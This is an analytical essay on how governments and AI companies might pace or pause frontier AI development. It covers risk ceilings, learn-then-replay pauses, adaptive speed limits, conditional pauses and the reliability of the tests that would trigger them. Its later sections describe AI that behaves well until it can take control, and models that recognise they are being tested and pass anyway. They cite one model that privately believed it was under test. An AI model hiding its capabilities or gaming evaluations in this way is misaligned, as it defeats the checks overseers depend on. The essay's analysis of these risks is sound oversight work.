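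In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter began with 1,224 signatures. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

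Mowshowitz thinks the letter's cautious wording allowed people with very different views to sign. Soares was glad of the letter but found it too mild. He points out that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. He would have liked the letter to ask for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubts the letter will change anything, because the US government doesn't want to give international bodies a say over an important military technology.

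In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the letter and called on companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

The first responses from the US and Chinese governments were hostile. When Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and said the United States had to beat China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, expected little from Congress, which was divided on the subject. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Chinese regulators take some of the danger seriously, though. In their updated safety framework, they say people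 should watch for AI progress that goes beyond human control.

Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is meant to let the two countries share methods for testing advanced models and warn each other about serious incidents (Business Standard 2026, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*). These are useful first steps towards checking compliance with an agreement, but they don't limit AI development.

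In November the two leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the countries would continue to compete. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chips for China a few days earlier. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

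Some members of Congress want to go much further than pacing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, and in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban before 2027. The bill has not become law, and if it did without an agreement with China, the United States would stop alone and eventually lose its lead.

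## How should the choice be made before anyone knows how fast safety improves?

Governments and companies have to decide how much to slow AI development before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Under the timing rule, the best wait can range from 5 years to several decades depending on that productivity. A policy that suits one rate of safety progress can do badly at another, so policies need to work fairly well at many rates or change as people learn more.

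### Two promises that can conflict

A regulator might promise both that AI will never become too dangerous and that a rival will never catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator can keep both promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, like the AI Futures Project's cap of 1 percent per company. The second is a deadline, so no level of capability may arrive more than a set number of months late.

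Gan's example again uses the AI Futures Project's judgements. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and a rival needs 12 months to catch up. The regulator therefore has 30 months in total.

Without any safety research, the most capable model at the end of takeoff would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to make a catastrophe about 94 percent likely within a month. The ceiling is about 0.05 a month for three companies together. Safety research has to cut the hazard 57-fold to get below that ceiling, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take just over 17 of the 30 months available.

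But the 2.9 months is a guess, which Gan derives from the AI Futures Project's estimate that its cap would lower the risk to around 40 percent. If research were half as productive as in Gan's base case, the reduction would take 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the two promises. The regulator cannot keep both on any schedule if research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the base case. That threshold may be higher, because a company also needs computing power to develop AI.

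### Learning first and catching up later

Gan suggests a plan called "learn-then-replay". For up to a year, the company stops improving its AI and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, up to a year late, while continuing safety research.

The plan works because computing power keeps growing during the first phase. Suppose a company starts with 100 units and would normally use 50 of them to make AI more capable. If its computing power doubles every six months, it has 400 units after a year. It can then begin the original schedule with 50 units, an eighth of the total. Six months later it needs 100 of its 800 units, which is still an eighth. The rest is available for safety research throughout.

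The cost depends on how unproductive safety research might be:

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for, compared with the base case | Time spent learning first | Customer services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No plan keeps both promises | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown whether any plan works | – | – |
| 69% | 12 months | 13% | 8% |
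| 100% | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |

The plan's 8 percent risk compares with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the plan's advantage, because the 75 percent assumes base-case research. If research did match the base case, the plan with a full year of learning would leave a risk of 2 percent.

Better evidence about safety research is therefore valuable even if it doesn't speed up the research. A regulator that could rule out safety improving more slowly than in the base case would need to take only about a third as much from customers.

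The loss over five years is only 13 percent partly because most of the value that Gan counts comes after takeoff, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. In the model, computing power grows even without revenue. A real company with no customers might struggle to pay for enough chips to double its computing power every six months, and without that growth it couldn't catch up with so small a loss.

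The plan also depends on early safety research still being useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became obsolete during takeoff, research would have to be at least 7 percent more productive than in the base case for the plan to work. Amodei's comparison of early models with bacteria suggests that such obsolescence is a real danger.

### All of the lead or none of it

Gan also compares pauses of different lengths, after which the company resumes its original schedule with more safety knowledge. The safest choice is either not to pause at all or to pause for the full 12-month lead.

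This differs from the timing rule, which usually gives a stopping point somewhere in between. Under that rule, safety research doesn't reduce the background danger of waiting. In Gan's model, that danger comes from the AI the company already has, and safety research makes that AI safer too. In a pause at the start of takeoff, the first month adds about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard and removes about 0.12. By the twelfth month, both numbers have fallen to roughly 40 percent of their original size. The reduction is still about fifty times the increase, so if the first month of waiting was worthwhile, the twelfth is too.

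With the usual amount of safety research, a pause that starts in the last two months of takeoff adds more danger than it removes. The existing model is already very dangerous by then, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Each extra month of pausing adds to the danger, so it is best not to pause at all then.

The result covers only the total hazard. Customers might prefer a shorter pause, and a government should hesitate to use its whole lead when the lead is an estimate. If the rival needed 9 months to catch up instead of the estimated 12, a 12-month pause would put the leader 3 months behind.

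### Rules that survive disappointing research

A ceiling fixes the hazard, so the length of the delay depends on how productive research is. Rules about how companies use their computing power do the opposite, because they fix the delay and leave the risk uncertain. Gan compares the two kinds by adjusting each rule to use exactly 12 months of lead. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every column:

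| Rule | Research 25% as productive as the base case | 50% | 100% | 150% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 60% | 40% | 16% | 7% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 54% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 81% | 68% | 55% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Over 99% | 96% | 65% | 15% |

The ceiling does worst when research is weak, because it slows a company only once its AI has become dangerous, and the company then spends months at that level while learning very little. The minimum shares and the pause move computing power into safety research earlier, so they reduce the risk in every column. They also did well in Gan's model of a race with a rival country, which makes them the safer choice for a regulator that is very unsure about research.

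If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent by slowing takeoff. The pause would still lower it to about 70 percent, because the overhang of computing power would move the company through the dangerous levels more quickly. This helps only because Gan assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous.

### Learning by waiting or by trying

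People are unsure how harmful AI will be, as well as being unsure about safety research. Whether they should hurry depends partly on how they can find out how harmful it will be.

In the model by Acemoglu and Lensman, people learn whether a technology is dangerous just by waiting. If it has a disastrous flaw, the flaw becomes apparent after 20 years on average, however few people use the technology. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance of a coming disaster lowers that to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. Industries that adopt the technology early gain little from those years and may be unable to give it up if the disaster comes. In the main example, half of them can't. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years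 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

These waits depend on people knowing roughly how much damage a disaster would do. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that the model doesn't include learning about the size of the damage, and considers a regulator who greatly overestimates it. People might then wait decades for a technology that was never very dangerous.

The economist Joshua Gans (not to be confused with Gan) makes the opposite assumption about learning. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to discover it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful. Ignoring any preference for earlier benefits, the best choice in the first period is:

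| Chance that AI is harmful | If people can stop using it | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Use it everywhere | Use it everywhere |
| 20% | Use it everywhere | Use it in two-thirds of cases |
| 30% | Use it everywhere | Don't use it |
| 50% | Don't use it | Don't use it |

If the chance of harm is 30 percent, using AI in the first period loses 0.2 on average, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 is −0.2. But people then know whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. There is a 70 percent chance that it isn't and they gain 1 in the second period, so the trial is worth 0.5 overall. If they couldn't stop, they would lose 0.2 on average in each period, and the knowledge would be of no use.

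An early trial is therefore a good idea if harm appears only in use and people can undo it. Slow adoption is better if laboratory tests or the passage of time reveal the harm, or if people can't go back. AI fits both descriptions. Companies can learn from customers that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and correct it. But an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control would pass any number of small trials, and people might not recover from the first trial that revealed the danger. Gans's argument works best for trials small enough that people could survive the worst result.

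Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a policy that fits this quite well, a "regulatory sandbox" in which industries where AI could do little damage may use it freely, while the most dangerous uses have to wait. They leave the study of learning from early use to future work.

### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator, but it has too little reason to be careful because it keeps a large share of the gains or suffers only part of the harm.

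The policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if the decision were its own, using only what it knows, and makes this the maximum. The company may always go more slowly. For example, the regulator might allow 10,000 copies of a new AI agent in January and 50,000 in July if nothing serious has gone wrong. If there were a serious incident in April, it could keep the limit at 10,000.

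This limit is better than a tax or a complete ban. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path. If the company does know more, it may choose to stay below the limit. The company cares less about harm than society does, so anything that worries it enough to slow down should worry society even more, and its extra caution never leaves society worse off on average than the regulator's own path would.

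Going slowly also preserves the choice to deploy more agents later. A society that deploys 10,000 agents this year can still deploy 50,000 next year, but it can't then go back to 10,000 if the technology is irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with this worst-case guarantee, only the speed limit would never give a regulator reason to replace it later, so companies can believe that it will last.

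Their result doesn't show how high the limit should be. They can include safety research by assuming that a dangerous technology has some chance of becoming safe over time, but the regulator would then need to estimate that chance. They also assume that the regulator can measure how far a company has scaled up and stop it at the limit, which is hard if the company is improving AI in secret.

### Conditional pauses

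A conditional pause begins when a danger sign chosen in advance appears. For example, companies might have to stop developing stronger models if an AI agent could copy itself onto outside computers and keep running without help. They could resume once they had good evidence that this was no longer dangerous.

This has some advantages over pausing immediately. Like other late pauses, it would give researchers stronger models to study, and nobody would have to give up anything in the meantime. People who disagree about the danger may also be able to agree on the sign, since those who think the sign will never appear expect the rule never to restrict them.

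IFP proposes something similar for automated AI research. Regulators would set thresholds for the activities most likely to cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power towards serving customers, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

But the sign has to appear at the right time. In one version of Gan's model, safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, but half of what researchers learn becomes obsolete. With the hazard ceiling loosened to 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause meets both requirements only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. A sign that appeared three months too early or too late would miss this window. If the pause starts too early, researchers don't learn enough that stays useful to protect the final models, and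 if it starts too late, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling.

### Preparing before deciding

Whichever sign people choose, they need to be able to act when it appears. Scott Alexander expects monitoring technology to take a year or two, which could be longer than takeoff itself.

Carlsmith recommends preparing for a slowdown first and deciding later whether to carry it out. This could be worthwhile. Suppose, for example, that there is a 25 percent chance that a slowdown will be necessary, and that it would then cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent. Being ready to slow down lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. In the other 75 percent of cases, people lose only the time and money they spent preparing.

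IFP recommends 23 preparatory steps, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US government's AI testing body), protection for whistleblowers, and a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. IFP wants each step to cost little or bring other benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, for example, would be useful anyway. IFP warns that an unprepared government might respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

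The main objection is that a government could abuse the ability to stop AI development. In the example above, a 2.5 percent chance of abuse as bad as the catastrophe would cancel the whole benefit. IFP partly answers this by ruling out any new regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse. Most of its steps provide information rather than the power to shut companies down. This makes them safer, but a government that took all 23 steps might still need a new law before it could slow anyone down.

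Some preparations may also conflict. IFP recommends both tighter controls on the equipment China uses to make chips and talks with China about verification. The controls could lengthen the American lead and give the United States more time to pause, but they may make China less willing to cooperate.

### Can people trust the signs?

A conditional pause is only as reliable as the tests that trigger it, and there are good reasons to doubt today's tests. In its October 2026 review, METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment. If those methods would give the same reassuring result whether the risk was high or low, that result is almost no evidence that the risk is low.

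Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that tests wrongly flag one safe model in ten. If the tests detect 90 percent of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If they detect half, the chance is 6 percent. If they flag only one dangerous model in ten, the same rate as for safe models, the chance is still 10 percent and the results provide no evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

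Using several tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent tests that each miss 20 percent of dangerous models would all miss the same one less than 1 percent of the time. But a model that recognises when people are testing it could pass all three. This is a realistic worry, because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

Measurements of AI progress can also conflict. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its Mythos models improving faster than the earlier trend, while independent benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. One set of results might have triggered a rule that required a pause when progress sped up, while the other might not have.

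Even an accurate sign can come too late. At full speed in Gan's example, the hazard passes the ceiling after about 13 months, and by then the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is about 18 percent. If people noticed two months later, that chance would be about 29 percent, and if they noticed three months later, about 39 percent. If they took as long to notice as Anthropic took to find its January incident, takeoff would already be over.

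One improvement would be to start the pause when evaluators can no longer show that a model is safe, rather than when they show that it is dangerous. METR's reassurance rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so under this rule developers would have to pause once those limits were no longer clear, unless they had strong evidence of alignment or good safeguards. The rule might already have applied in some form, since METR considered it plausible in November that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

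A rule this strict would cause more false alarms. In the main example of the timing rule, an unnecessary three-month pause adds only about 0.02 percentage points to humanity's risk, so many false alarms would be worth accepting to avoid missing one dangerous model. But about 15 million people die every three months, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. And if a rival could catch up in a year, four false alarms would use up the lead before a real one came.
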